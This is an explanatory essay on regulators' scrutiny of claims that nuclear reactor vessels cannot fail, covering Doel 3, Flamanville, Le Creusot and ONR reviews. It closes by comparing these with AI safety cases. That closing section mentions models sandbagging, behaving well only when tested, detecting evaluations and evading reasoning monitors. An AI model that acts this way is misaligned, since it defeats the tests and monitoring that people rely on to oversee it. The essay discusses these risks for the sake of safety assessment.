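- The reactor vessels contained more phosphorus than either VB395 or KS02, which might make them respond differently to neutrons.
- The pattern of flaws near the inner surface of Doel 3 looked cut off, and the makers might have repaired the surface without recording it.
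- The calculations left out stresses that manufacture might have locked into the steel.

FANC partly agreed with this expert about the embrittlement formula and made Electrabel revise it before accepting it. The other points are hard to settle, since most of them concern metal that nobody could sample. The low loads on the flakes are a good answer to the first two, because a flaw that is harmless even in fully brittle steel is also harmless in steel that is slightly worse than assumed. They are a weaker answer to the last two, which are doubts about the stresses and the flaw map that engineers used to calculate those loads.

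The independent reviewers did not test that map. The nine experts assumed it was correct, and the ultrasonic inspection was outside Oak Ridge's remit. Bel V and the authorised inspection company, AIB-Vinçotte, did examine the map. Only a large error in it could change the conclusion, because a flaw would have to be four times as large as the inspection indicated to double the stress intensity.

Political opponents of the plants remained unpersuaded. In January 2016, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament published a commentary on FANC's decision, *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS*. INRAG (2018), a paper from an international group of nuclear risk specialists, attributes the commentary to Ilse Tweer. The Greens' summary puts "most likely" in quotation marks when it reports Electrabel's explanation of the flaws. They had a point, since nobody had proved where the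 flaws came from.

Doel 3 closed in September 2022 and Tihange 2 at the end of January 2023 (Energy Market Price, 2025). These dates followed from a 2003 law limiting Belgian reactors to 40 years, not from the flaws. Germany's environment minister nevertheless welcomed the closure of Tihange 2 as a gain in safety for both countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Electrabel's *Doel 3 is permanently shut down* gives 2026 as the planned start of decommissioning work. Once engineers can cut into the vessel, they could check directly how the flaws formed and how tough the steel around them is.

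The discovery also affected Britain, where only Sizewell B has a vessel of this kind. ONR's *Sizewell B* (2013) reports that the regulator asked the station to review its manufacturing and inspection records. The records alone could not rule out the same problem, because the Belgian records had looked clean too. The owner also proposed more inspections, and ONR accepted its case for continued operation.

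### The vessel head and bottom at Flamanville 3

The problem at Flamanville 3, an EPR in Normandy, was found before the reactor started. French law requires the makers of important nuclear components to show that the metal has the required properties throughout its volume, not just where they usually take samples. In 2011 the regulator, ASN, asked for this evidence. Areva proposed to cut up a vessel head that it had forged for another EPR by the same method as the domed head and bottom of the Flamanville vessel.

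The results came in 2014. Steel near the centre of the dome contained too much carbon, which makes steel harder but less tough. Areva also ran impact tests, in which a swinging hammer breaks a notched bar and the machine records how much energy the bar absorbs. ONR gives the figures:

| Property | Required | Measured near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon content | At most 0.22% | About 0.30% |
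| Impact energy, single test | At least 60 joules | 36 to 64 joules |
| Impact energy, average | At least 80 joules | 52 joules |

Chemical analysis of the parts at Flamanville showed a similar pattern of carbon. It arose because carbon and impurities collect in the last part of an ingot to solidify, which the forge should have removed. For earlier reactors, the forge had used smaller ingots and a casting method that concentrated the impure metal where workers could easily cut it off. The EPR parts came from conventional ingots weighing 156 tonnes, and some of the impure metal ended up in the middle of the dome.

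The good record of earlier vessel heads was weak evidence about the new ones, because the ingot size and casting method were different. Areva could still say that it had used a proven material, since the type of steel was well established.

After considering Areva's case that the parts were strong enough despite the carbon, ASN allowed the bottom to be used with extra inspections, but accepted the head only until 2025, when the owner, EDF, was to replace it. The bottom is welded to the rest of the vessel and would be far harder to replace than the head, which is bolted on. The reactor did not supply power until December 2024. By then, ASN had agreed to let EDF delay replacing the head until the first major refuelling shutdown, which EDF planned for 2026.

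The argument from manufacture failed, so the case for using steel that was less tough than specified had to rest on the fracture analysis. The test exposed the problem because Areva destroyed a complete forging. Paperwork and ultrasonic scanning could not have measured the toughness at the centre of the dome.

The case also complicates ONR's advice to reduce the number of welds. Fewer welds require larger forgings, made from larger ingots that are harder to make uniform. ONR now tells designers to balance the benefit of fewer welds against this difficulty. The large forging that eliminates a weld in the UK EPR's vessel may still be the better choice, but it needs as much scrutiny as the weld would have had.

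### The records at Le Creusot

The Flamanville parts came from Areva's forge at Le Creusot. After the carbon problem emerged, Areva reviewed the forge's past work, and in 2016 it disclosed irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files, some dating back to the 1960s. Staff had omitted, altered or inconsistently recorded test results and manufacturing details.

An altered file removes a reason for believing that the component is sound, although the component may not be defective. It can also mislead engineers who use the recorded figures to calculate toughness or embrittlement. Ordinary quality assurance is poor at catching alterations, because an auditor who compares the file with the specification will find that they match. To detect them, someone outside the forge has to watch the tests or measure the steel again.

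For Hinkley Point C, whose reactors are also EPRs, ONR concluded that the forging methods for the main pressure circuit would keep the risk of hydrogen cracking low, and that the inspections were adequate to "detect and report" flaws like those in Belgium. The word "report" matters because the Belgian flaws were detectable but did not appear in the reports.

### What defenders and critics conclude

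Defenders of the British approach can say that it has never assumed perfect manufacture, that it requires overlapping arguments to guard against mistakes like these, and that the components did not fail. Doel 3 is the strongest example. The forge left thousands of flaws, the factory inspectors did not report them, the 2012 inspection underestimated their size, and the test steel became unexpectedly brittle, but the calculations still showed a large margin.

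Critics can answer that the margin was partly luck, because nobody at the forge chose to make the flakes lie parallel to the wall. Forging does favour this orientation, because it flattens the impure zones where flakes form. A single 15 mm flake, a typical size at Doel 3, would also not be dangerous if it cut straight into the wall, since the critical depth in the earlier worked example was 63 mm. The greater danger was that neighbouring flakes might have joined up through the wall. Inspectors searched for such links with angled probes and found no significant ones, but the makers had done nothing to prevent them.

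The way inspectors found the flaws also supports the critics. At Doel 3 they were looking for a different kind of crack, and at Sizewell A they began with different welds. This is a good argument for the speculative inspections that ONR wants. It also suggests that some mistakes remain undiscovered because nobody has yet had a reason to look for them.

The Belgian vessels suggest that manufacturing evidence is badly wrong for roughly 0.5% of vessels (two out of about 400 in the world). The true figure could be higher, because other vessels may have undiscovered flaws. Counting the two as separate cases could also be misleading, since the same manufacturer made both in the same way. A figure of 0.5% is far too high for an owner to rest a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per year mainly on the manufacturer's records, although it is not the chance that a vessel will burst.

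Confidence in one safety argument can also lead an owner to neglect another. *Discovery of a crack in boiler superheater penetration*, an incident report in the archive of the Dutch documentation centre Laka, describes a crack that workers found in November 1999 while repairing a different weld in a reactor's boiler. The safety case had called failure of the cracked weld unlikely, a weaker claim than calling it incredible, so the operator did not routinely monitor the weld. By the time workers found the crack, the weld seemed to have little margin left before failure, and the operator shut down a second reactor in case it had the same problem.

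## How the Office for Nuclear Regulation examines the claim

ONR's inspectors judge the work of the licensee and its suppliers, mostly from documents. They do not scan a vessel's welds or break its test pieces themselves. They have time to read only some of the documents, so whether they notice a weak argument depends on which ones they choose and on what colleagues in other fields tell them.

### The inspectors and their colleagues

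A claim that a vessel will not burst goes to a structural integrity inspector, a specialist in how metal components crack, age and break. ONR's *General guidance for the Mechanical Engineering and Structural Integrity (MESI) Specialism Group* puts these specialists in one group with the mechanical engineers, who deal with equipment such as valves. For the UK ABWR and the BWRX-300, both boiling water reactors, one inspector wrote the structural integrity assessment in the first person, as a personal judgement.

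Inspectors in other fields help decide whether a component needs the claim. ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Structural Integrity* (2025), on the BWRX-300, describes how the inspectors divide the work. Fault studies inspectors advise on the direct results of a break, such as whether the core would stay covered. Internal hazards inspectors advise on the indirect results, such as a broken pipe hitting another one. Chemistry inspectors advise on how the reactor's water will affect the metal over its life.

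ONR can also hire outside engineers. For the UK ABWR it used the consultancy Frazer-Nash, partly because the designer, Hitachi-GE, had supplied so many documents and partly because ONR lacked expertise in some areas. The consultants repeated some of the defect tolerance calculations and reviewed the main reports. The BWRX-300 inspector used no contractors.

### Checks the licensee must already have made

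ONR expects the licensee to have looked for weaknesses before an inspector sees the case. In its guide on metal structures, ONR asks for checking, verification and independent review in proportion to the importance of the case. The site licence also requires a nuclear safety committee to advise the licensee. For components of the highest reliability, ONR also wants a third party to watch the manufacturer's work.

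ONR wants the licensee to examine test reports even for bolts, before fitting any on which safety depends. It warns that experience has shown suppliers' certificates and the markings on bolt heads are not enough to guarantee a bolt's strength. Examining the reports would catch a wrong certificate, but not altered test results like those found at Le Creusot.

During Generic Design Assessment there may be no licensee yet, so the reactor's designer has to make the case. A future licensee then takes over that case and any issues ONR has left unresolved.

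### What ONR can demand

Generic Design Assessment is voluntary, and ONR's main power during it is to withhold approval of the design. Inspectors send a regulatory query when they need something clarified. They issue a regulatory observation for a larger gap, and ONR publishes it with the designer's plan to address it. Three of the observations on the UK ABWR concerned the vessel directly: how Hitachi-GE would show that it could not fracture, how it had designed the vessel, and what it had specified for the steel and welds. At the end, ONR records minor shortfalls, as well as assessment findings that a future licensee must resolve.

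Once a company holds a licence, ONR can refuse consent for the next stage of construction or for a restart after a periodic shutdown. It can also order a reactor to shut down. ONR tells inspectors to consider enforcement if a plant clearly exceeds the upper level of risk and has no long-term prospect of improving. An inspector who wanted a shutdown would first have to convince ONR's management.

### Three components on the UK ABWR

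ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Structural Integrity* (2017) came at the end of a four-year review of the UK ABWR. Hitachi-GE sorted the reactor's metal components by what would happen if they broke. It put three in the top class, for failures that would cause severe core damage and a large release outside the site:

- the reactor pressure vessel
- the main steam pipes, as far as the containment wall
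- the inner set of isolation valves, which close those pipes in an emergency.

The classification drew quite fine distinctions. The outer isolation valves were in a lower class, although Hitachi-GE intended to make them to the same standard as the inner ones. The failure of a single stud holding down the vessel's lid was also in the lower class, because the lid would stay on, but the failure of several studs together was in the top class.

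Hitachi-GE also defined an intermediate class for components whose failure would damage the core but leave the containment able to prevent a large release. It put no components in this class, and the inspector did not decide what evidence one would need. The inspector would presumably want more than compliance with the design code and less than the full case for a vessel, but ONR expected it to be difficult to agree on the details with a licensee.

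The inspector examined every component in the top class, many in the next, and one from each of the lowest two. The inspector also took novelty into account, since Britain had never operated a boiling water reactor and this one had a large vessel with many openings in the bottom.

Frazer-Nash graded its comments from 1, for a significant safety problem, to 4, for a minor point. It made 30 comments on the main report about the vessel, nine at grade 3 and 21 at grade 4. Hitachi-GE answered them and revised the report. One minor comment, about leak detection and the lack of a leak-before-break argument, stayed open. The inspector did not think this was a reason to delay the design, because ONR generally accepts leak-before-break only as a supporting argument.

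### Breaks the designer had ruled out too easily

The most serious challenges concerned how Hitachi-GE classified components, because a component's class determines how much evidence it needs. If Hitachi-GE had underestimated the consequences of a break, a component could have been put in too low a class, and nobody would have asked for evidence that its failure was incredible.

An internal hazards inspector identified one problem late in the review. During a shutdown, workers may open an access tunnel into the containment. If a pipe below the level of the fuel broke while the tunnel was open, water could run into the reactor building unless somebody closed a hatch. Hitachi-GE argued that the pressure would be low, that the tunnel was normally closed except for maintenance, and that people would notice a flood. It based its analysis on a leak from a slit in the vessel's drain line and said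 a complete break could be discounted.

This was an incredibility-of-failure claim for a pipe outside the top class, and Hitachi-GE had not offered the evidence such a claim requires. ONR did not accept it. A future licensee would have to consider every reasonably practicable way of blocking the flood path, including built-in equipment. It would also have to recheck every component's class, because Hitachi-GE had assumed that a failure at full power was always the worst case.

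ONR and Hitachi-GE also disagreed about pipe whip, the violent swing of a broken pipe as fluid rushes out of it. To decide whether a whipping pipe would break the pipe it hit, Hitachi-GE used American experiments in which pressurised pipes struck each other. It drew a boundary through the 32 results to separate the pipes that had cracked from those that had not. The American researchers had warned that the results were scattered, and had divided the boundary values by √2 to set their own recommended limits. Hitachi-GE left out this factor, which would have cut the deformation it allowed by about 29%.

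Hitachi-GE had some good arguments. The experimenters had counted a crack through the pipe wall as a failure, whereas Hitachi-GE assumed that a failed pipe would break completely. The inspector added that the pipes in the experiments were under almost twice the stress of similar pipes in the UK ABWR, which made the reactor's pipes less likely to fail. But nobody had shown that these points made up for the missing factor, and the inspector would not accept a claim of integrity based on raw test data.

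In another calculation, a whipping pipe hit a steel frame and stopped 0.7 metres from its nearest neighbour. The inspector pointed out that the part of the pipe beyond the frame would keep moving and might cover the remaining distance.

By then there was no time for new analysis. ONR left the future licensee to revise every pipe whip calculation that used the criterion and to work out whether any component belonged in a different class. In another finding, ONR required the licensee to check whether fragments from bursting equipment could cause similar damage.

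### Smaller challenges

Many of the inspector's other questions tested whether a design choice was as safe as was reasonably practicable. The lid of the vessel was to be a dome welded from curved plates, and larger plates would have needed less welding. Hitachi-GE said its supplier's machines could not handle larger plates. The inspector asked whether another supplier could, or whether this one could buy bigger machines. Hitachi-GE answered that either change might lower the quality of the steel, and that it had worked with the supplier for many years and trusted its safety culture. The inspector thought this a strong argument but noted that other companies could make larger plates, and recorded a minor shortfall so that a licensee would reconsider the choice.

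The inspector also examined how Hitachi-GE would measure the strength of the steam valves. The company planned to test a block of metal cast alongside each valve, and to show that such blocks were representative by cutting up a complete valve bought for other trials. The inspector had heard that this valve would come from a different supplier, which would have meant that cutting it up showed little about the valves in the reactor. Hitachi-GE replied that the supplier and production method would be the same. The inspector accepted this, on the condition that a licensee would have to show again that the blocks were representative if anything changed.

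Hitachi-GE was less convincing about inspections of the structures inside the vessel, where it could not rule out stress corrosion cracking over 60 years. It proposed to look for cracks with remote cameras that could show a wire 0.025 mm thick. American operators of boiling water reactors recommend a system that can show one about half as thick. Even in good conditions, inspectors find only about 80% of cracks 0.02 mm wide, and new cracks may be narrower. ONR concluded that Hitachi-GE had not shown that the cameras would find the cracks they had to find under the safety case.

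These challenges mostly led to better documents, further questions for a licensee, or an explanation that satisfied the inspector. For example, Hitachi-GE repeatedly revised its report on component classes in response to ONR's comments. A review can also change the hardware. In its assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor, ONR credited the designer with several modifications that made inspection more reliable.

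### How much the approval was worth

The inspector recommended that ONR approve the UK ABWR despite the 21 findings left for a future licensee. Some of these were routine, such as one requiring the licensee to control which edition of the design code it used. But the findings on flooding, pipe whip and flying fragments meant that the list of three top-class components was provisional.

ONR could defend this because approval of a design is not permission to build it. A licensee would have had to resolve the findings before ONR allowed construction and operation, and some findings depended on pipe layouts or suppliers that nobody had chosen. But a licensee that discovered a fourth top-class component would have had to find the extra evidence when the design was already largely fixed. Hitachi abandoned its plan to build the reactor at Wylfa in Wales in 2020, so no licensee has had to resolve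 the findings.

The review is good evidence that ONR's inspectors question claims in detail, and that they catch some errors only because specialists in different fields share their findings. It is weaker evidence that they catch most errors, since the flooding problem surprised the structural integrity inspector near the end of the four-year review.

### The BWRX-300's vessel

ONR's assessment of the BWRX-300, published in December 2025, was much less detailed. GE Hitachi, since renamed GE Vernova Hitachi, asked for only the first two steps of the process and has no plans for a third. At this stage ONR looks for any fundamental problem that could prevent it from allowing the reactor to be built. The company has to present its claims and arguments but not yet the evidence for them.

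The inspector focused on the vessel, because it would probably need the highest level of reliability, and on features that the UK ABWR did not have. The inspector did not re-examine compliance with the American design code, which Sizewell B has used for decades, or the control rod openings, which resembled those ONR had already assessed.

GE Hitachi had not yet sorted its components into classes or formally made a high-integrity claim for any of them. After consulting a fault studies colleague about the company's plans for analysing accidents, the structural integrity inspector concluded that GE Hitachi would later make the claim for the vessel, so it was worth checking whether the vessel could meet the requirements.

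The vessel is unusually tall. Inside it, a long cylinder called the chimney guides the steam and hot water upwards. This mixture is lighter than the cooler water outside the chimney, and the difference in weight drives the circulation without pumps. The inspector had no objection to the chimney, but wanted a future safety case to consider fatigue where a cooling pipe passes through both the vessel wall and the chimney.

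The design has fewer openings in the vessel than earlier boiling water reactors, and the company has put them above the fuel where it can. This reduces welding and makes it less likely that a broken pipe would uncover the core. The company also used a three-dimensional model to check whether inspectors could reach the welds, including those on the bottom of the vessel. The inspector approved of these measures and of the company's plan to limit the elements in the steel that make embrittlement worse.

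The most novel parts are the isolation valves, which are bolted to the vessel in pairs, each pair in one body. If a steam pipe breaks further along, either valve can stop the flow, so the pipe may not need to be in the top class. ONR regards this as a good way to avoid claiming very high reliability for the pipe. But the fault studies inspector pointed out that the reactor has fewer systems for injecting water than other designs and relies heavily on the valves closing. The valve bodies may themselves need the highest reliability, which would shift part of the burden of proof from the pipe to the valves. The nuclear industry has little experience of proving such reliability for valves of this kind.

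The inspector found no fundamental shortfall but listed what a future safety case must add:

- the reasons for putting each component in its class
- proof that the manufacturer can achieve the required material properties
- an adequate defect size margin, based on a validated inspection.

The second and third items make up most of the technical case for a vessel. The result therefore means that GE Hitachi understands what it will have to prove, but it provides very little evidence about whether the vessel will be good enough.

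The company also has to settle a difference between American and British approaches to pipe breaks. Under American guidance, a designer can place certain lengths of pipe in a "break exclusion zone", where the effects of a break do not have to be considered. In Britain the designer has to analyse the break first, and can discount it only with the evidence required for a highest reliability component. British, American and Canadian regulators met in November 2024 and agreed that they needed to do more work to align their approaches. Some changes proposed for the Canadian plant, such as defect tolerance assessments, would bring break exclusion closer to British expectations, but GE Hitachi could not say whether it would adopt them in Britain. The company did not use break exclusion for its highest reliability claims, so the inspector could reach a judgement without settling the matter.

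### Expectations that nobody had written down

It was difficult for companies from abroad to know what ONR wanted when its guidance was written for a single experienced licensee. This problem emerged at a workshop that ONR organised with the Forum for Engineering Structural Integrity, a British professional body, before revising its guide in April 2020.

ONR responded by adding explanations to the guide, especially on how large a margin a defect tolerance assessment should show and why ONR wants owners to qualify their inspections. For example, an experienced British engineer would have known that the target margin of two came from the Sizewell B studies, but a designer in Japan or the United States might not have.

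Unwritten expectations are unfair to newcomers, who may finish a design before they learn that it needs different forgings or better access for inspection. These expectations can also be bad for safety, because neither the inspector nor the licensee questions an assumption that both take for granted. Newcomers force ONR to explain its reasons, and ONR may find that a reason it struggles to explain is a poor one.

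### The 2026 principles

ONR's new draft of the Safety Assessment Principles uses shorter and more general statements. One aim was to avoid prescribing methods by accident, according to ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026), which invited comments from 27 July to 18 September. ONR used artificial intelligence, with human oversight, to help with drafting.

The changes to the principles on metal structures are large:

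| Subject | 2014 principles | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reliability components | Three principles, EMC.1 to EMC.3 | One principle, EMC.1, in four parts |
| Evidence for the claim | A list of sixteen items | Evidence of "the necessary level of integrity", with no list |
| Other principles on metal structures | Thirty | Six, with more general principles on materials and defects |
| Third-party inspection | A separate principle | No separate principle among those on metal structures, materials and defects |

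The first two parts of the new EMC.1 keep the old demands about defects. In the other two, ONR asks for a comprehensive understanding of the science and for evidence covering the most demanding situations. ONR still calls for "a higher burden of proof" than for other components, and for a margin between the defects that matter and those an examination can find.

A licensee could not use the new wording to justify a weaker case for a vessel, because the central demands are the same. Losing the list matters more for inspectors and newcomers. A designer who reads only the draft will not learn that ONR expects, for example, specimens of the vessel's steel to monitor embrittlement, or a process for learning from other plants.

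The list also appears in ONR's guide on metal structures, where ONR now prefers to put such detail. The guide was due for review in April 2026, and the December 2025 assessment of the BWRX-300 still cited the existing issue, 7.1. That issue is arranged around the old principles, so ONR will have to rewrite much of it once the new ones take effect. Simplifying the principles will have lost little if the next issue keeps the sixteen items, but if it drops them, newcomers will again have to guess things that experienced people know.

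ONR will also update its framework for judging risk when it receives a government panel's findings on how much nuclear risk is tolerable, and it may revise the framework again after publishing the final version.

### Whether regulation has outgrown the risk

The pressure to simplify comes partly from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government set up in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton. In its final report that November, the Taskforce argued that British nuclear regulation had become too complicated and too cautious for the risks involved. It said companies and regulators were spending a lot of time and money on small reductions in already very low risks, which helped make Britain an extremely expensive place to build reactors. It made 47 recommendations for a simpler and more proportionate system.

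The draft principles move in this direction. ONR proposes to rename its objectives for broadly acceptable risk "Regulatory Focus Levels" and to tell inspectors not to seek further improvements once a plant meets them. It would also relax some of the levels. For a member of the public living near a site, the level for normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. People in Britain receive about 2.7 millisieverts a year on average from all sources, most of it natural, so it is reasonable to ask whether inspectors should spend time on doses below 0.1.

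The Taskforce's argument is much weaker for a reactor vessel, because a vessel's risk is low only if the evidence for its integrity is good, and much of that evidence exists because regulators insisted on it. Citing the low risk as a reason to collect less evidence would be as circular as the misuse of ALARP. Extra inspection work on the steam generators at Hinkley Point C dealt with a real stress in the metal, which shows that caution can be useful.

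Supporters of reform can answer that some questions to a designer are less valuable than that one. The inspector of the UK ABWR spent time on the size of the petals in the vessel's lid and eventually largely agreed with the designer. Each such question takes the designer weeks of work, and a reactor that is never built because of the cost does not improve safety if a dirtier source of power is used instead. But nobody could have known beforehand that the petals would be a minor matter and the flooding of the reactor building a serious one.

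The new rule about when inspectors can stop asking questions would hardly affect vessels. The figures that ONR lists as revised are all doses to individuals. They do not include its objective for accidents that kill 100 people or more, and no owner could credibly claim that a vessel meets that objective. An inspector could therefore never conclude that a vessel had met the level and needed no further questions, unless the government's panel leads ONR to change the objective.

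## AI developers' claims that a failure cannot happen

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also argue that certain failures will not happen. A developer might tell a regulator that its model, the trained program behind a system such as a chatbot, could not help an amateur attack a power station's computers, or that the model would never deceive its users. If no safeguard would limit the harm should such a claim prove false, safety depends entirely on the claim being true, as it does when a nuclear operator claims that a reactor vessel will not fail.

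AI developers know less about their product than steelmakers know about theirs. Steelmakers specify how tough their steel should be before they cast the ingot. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. The model's behaviour can also change with the wording of a request or with further training. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that firm updates it.

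Developers' claims rest on four kinds of support:

- "It cannot": the model lacks the ability to cause the harm.
- "We have ruled it out": tests put the model below a level of capability that the developer defined in advance.
- "It would not": the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.
- "It is proved": a mathematical proof excludes the harm.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also describes "control" arguments, in which the developer relies on safeguards such as monitoring. These arguments amount to claiming a line of protection, so they are closer to the case for an ordinary pump than to the case for a vessel. The paper gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe while a system is in use. The figure is only an illustration, but it is 10,000 times TAGSI's yearly figure for an incredible vessel failure.

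### "It cannot"

In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with every safeguard removed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. Several of them belonged to the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. Their template has four main steps:

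| Step | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A technical person with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure | An easier route to harm that nobody listed |
| Proxy tasks | Hacking exercises in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text | Exercises unlike real attacks, or ones chosen because the model does badly at them |
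| Elicitation | Testers improve the instructions, add software tools and train the model on worked examples | Outsiders with better tools or data, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Result | With the model's help, the non-expert still does worse than a cybersecurity apprentice | Errors in the testing, or a wrong estimate of what an apprentice can do |

The developer begins with the least sophisticated attacks that could do serious harm. If the model can't help with those, Goemans and colleagues think it is unlikely to be dangerous with other attacks. This assumption is less safe for AI models than for people, who normally learn simple skills first. A model may fail an easy exercise and then solve a harder one that resembles its training data.

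Testers set the pass mark by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search, and then how much better they do with the model. These trials are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. It serves the same purpose as inspection qualification for a vessel. A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers would have got a high score from a capable model. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep going until further effort brings little improvement.

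They also suggest setting the pass mark low, to allow for improvements that outsiders might make later. Suppose an apprentice scores 50% on the exercises and the model scores 30%. If new tools raised the model's score by half, it would reach 45%, still below the apprentice. If they doubled it, the model would reach 60% and the argument would fail. Engineers can calculate how much a given loss of toughness shrinks the crack a vessel can tolerate, but AI developers have no comparable formula for how much next year's tools will add to a model's score.

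A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Training a model on correct solutions should reveal hidden abilities, but this can fail if the solutions are poorly suited to the model.

Developers cannot write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the template treats new kinds of attack separately. The developer promises to watch for them after release and to take the model offline if necessary. This part of the case relies on protection rather than inability. Harm could spread before anyone noticed, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it.

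Clymer and colleagues add the premise that the model must remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it. An inability argument therefore becomes less reliable over time, much as a toughness measurement does for a reactor vessel exposed to neutrons.

### "We have ruled it out"

The largest developers have published safety frameworks containing capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its corresponding level "High".

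A company that has ruled out that a model reaches a capability threshold is making a limited inability claim. It is confident that one version of the model, tested in certain ways, falls below a threshold the company set. The model may still be able to do harm below that threshold. The claim also assumes that the threshold is in the right place and that the tests would reveal a model approaching it. Tests stop being useful when models score near the maximum, because a model just below the threshold and one well above it may then get the same result.

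A company that says it cannot rule out that its model has reached a capability threshold has not shown that the model is dangerous, though people easily misread the announcement that way. Similarly, an inspector who cannot declare a weld sound has not necessarily found a crack.

The companies also set the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. ONR, by contrast, does not lower its minimum standard for a vessel when another owner builds a worse one.

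### "It would not"

Once a model can cause harm, its developer may argue that it would not do so. Clymer and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument. Its premises are that the model behaved well in reliable tests across a wide range of circumstances and that it will keep behaving well in use.

The second premise can be false if users put the model in situations the testers did not try, or if a very rare input triggers bad behaviour. A model might also behave well only during testing. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls finding out what a model will do "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

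Statistics give as little support to these claims as they do to claims about vessels. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent and realistic tests, the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3%, by the same rule used for reactor years. Software tests are much faster than accumulating reactor years, so a developer could run a million and bring the limit down to three in a million. But a popular model may carry out ten million tasks in a day, and at that rate it would misbehave 30 times a day. The million tests would also have to resemble real use, and all of the results would be unreliable if the model could detect that it was being tested.

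### "It is proved"

Some researchers want to replace testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

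Proponents of safety proofs argue that tests only sample a system's behaviour, whereas a proof covers every situation in the world model, including many that no tester would think of. A simple program can check the proof, so a regulator need not trust the proof's author. AI systems can also do much of the work of finding proofs, which used to be too laborious to be practical for large programs.

Critics doubt the other two parts. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, and that how well it applies to the physical world depends on how well the symbols describe that world. Nobody has a model of human beings or living cells accurate enough to prove that a general-purpose AI system will not harm them. It is also hard to define "harm" mathematically without leaving something out.

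A flaw in Wi-Fi security shows how a correct proof can give false comfort. Mathematicians had proved that a central part of the WPA2 standard was secure, but in 2017 researchers found a serious weakness in it. The proofs were correct but left out the step in how devices handle their encryption keys where the weakness lay.

Proponents can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that some tasks, such as controlling part of an electricity grid, are narrow enough to describe well. This is a good reply for narrow systems. For a general-purpose assistant, doubt about the description of the world may be at least as great as the original doubt about the system's behaviour. The software proof in Bloomfield and Littlewood's example similarly depended on its specification.

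### When developers stopped ruling things out

Developers relied on the other three kinds of claim when they released the leading models of 2025 and 2026, and the first two weakened quickly.

Before Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had concluded that none of its models had crossed its weapons threshold. It released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, explaining in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not rule out that this model had crossed the threshold, though it did not claim that it had. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%.

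In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical risks. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In November 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 was below the company's next thresholds, but reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that the model had reached them.

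In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having "High" cybersecurity capability, again as a precaution. Little more than a year earlier, Goemans and colleagues had published a template for arguing that a model could not do serious cyber harm. AISI later recorded some of its largest ever gains on long hacking exercises when it tested two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

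The developers deserve some credit for giving up a claim when the evidence for it became weak, and for adding safeguards before anyone had proved that the models were dangerous. Electrabel, by contrast, restarted its reactors in 2013 before the tests on embrittlement were complete. But each AI developer also chose its own tests and judged the results.

Developers can now rule out fewer capabilities, so they have relied more on claims about how models behave, as Clymer and colleagues had expected. These claims are usually about degree. In October 2025, Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models called the risk very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview appeared to be its best aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably acted as intended, and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because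 people give a more capable model harder work and wider access, so its rare lapses can do more damage.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* found worrying signs in the same document and urged policymakers to consider what such a model might do on its own, as well as what criminals might use it for. The concern is reasonable, but it is the Institute's interpretation. Anthropic had compared the model with its predecessors, not claimed that it would never misbehave.

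The evidence for such claims is becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety report published with the model) notes that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and engineered inability

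A developer might try to make a model incapable of dangerous tasks by leaving dangerous material out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed data related to cyberattacks from two stages of training but kept the model's general programming skills.

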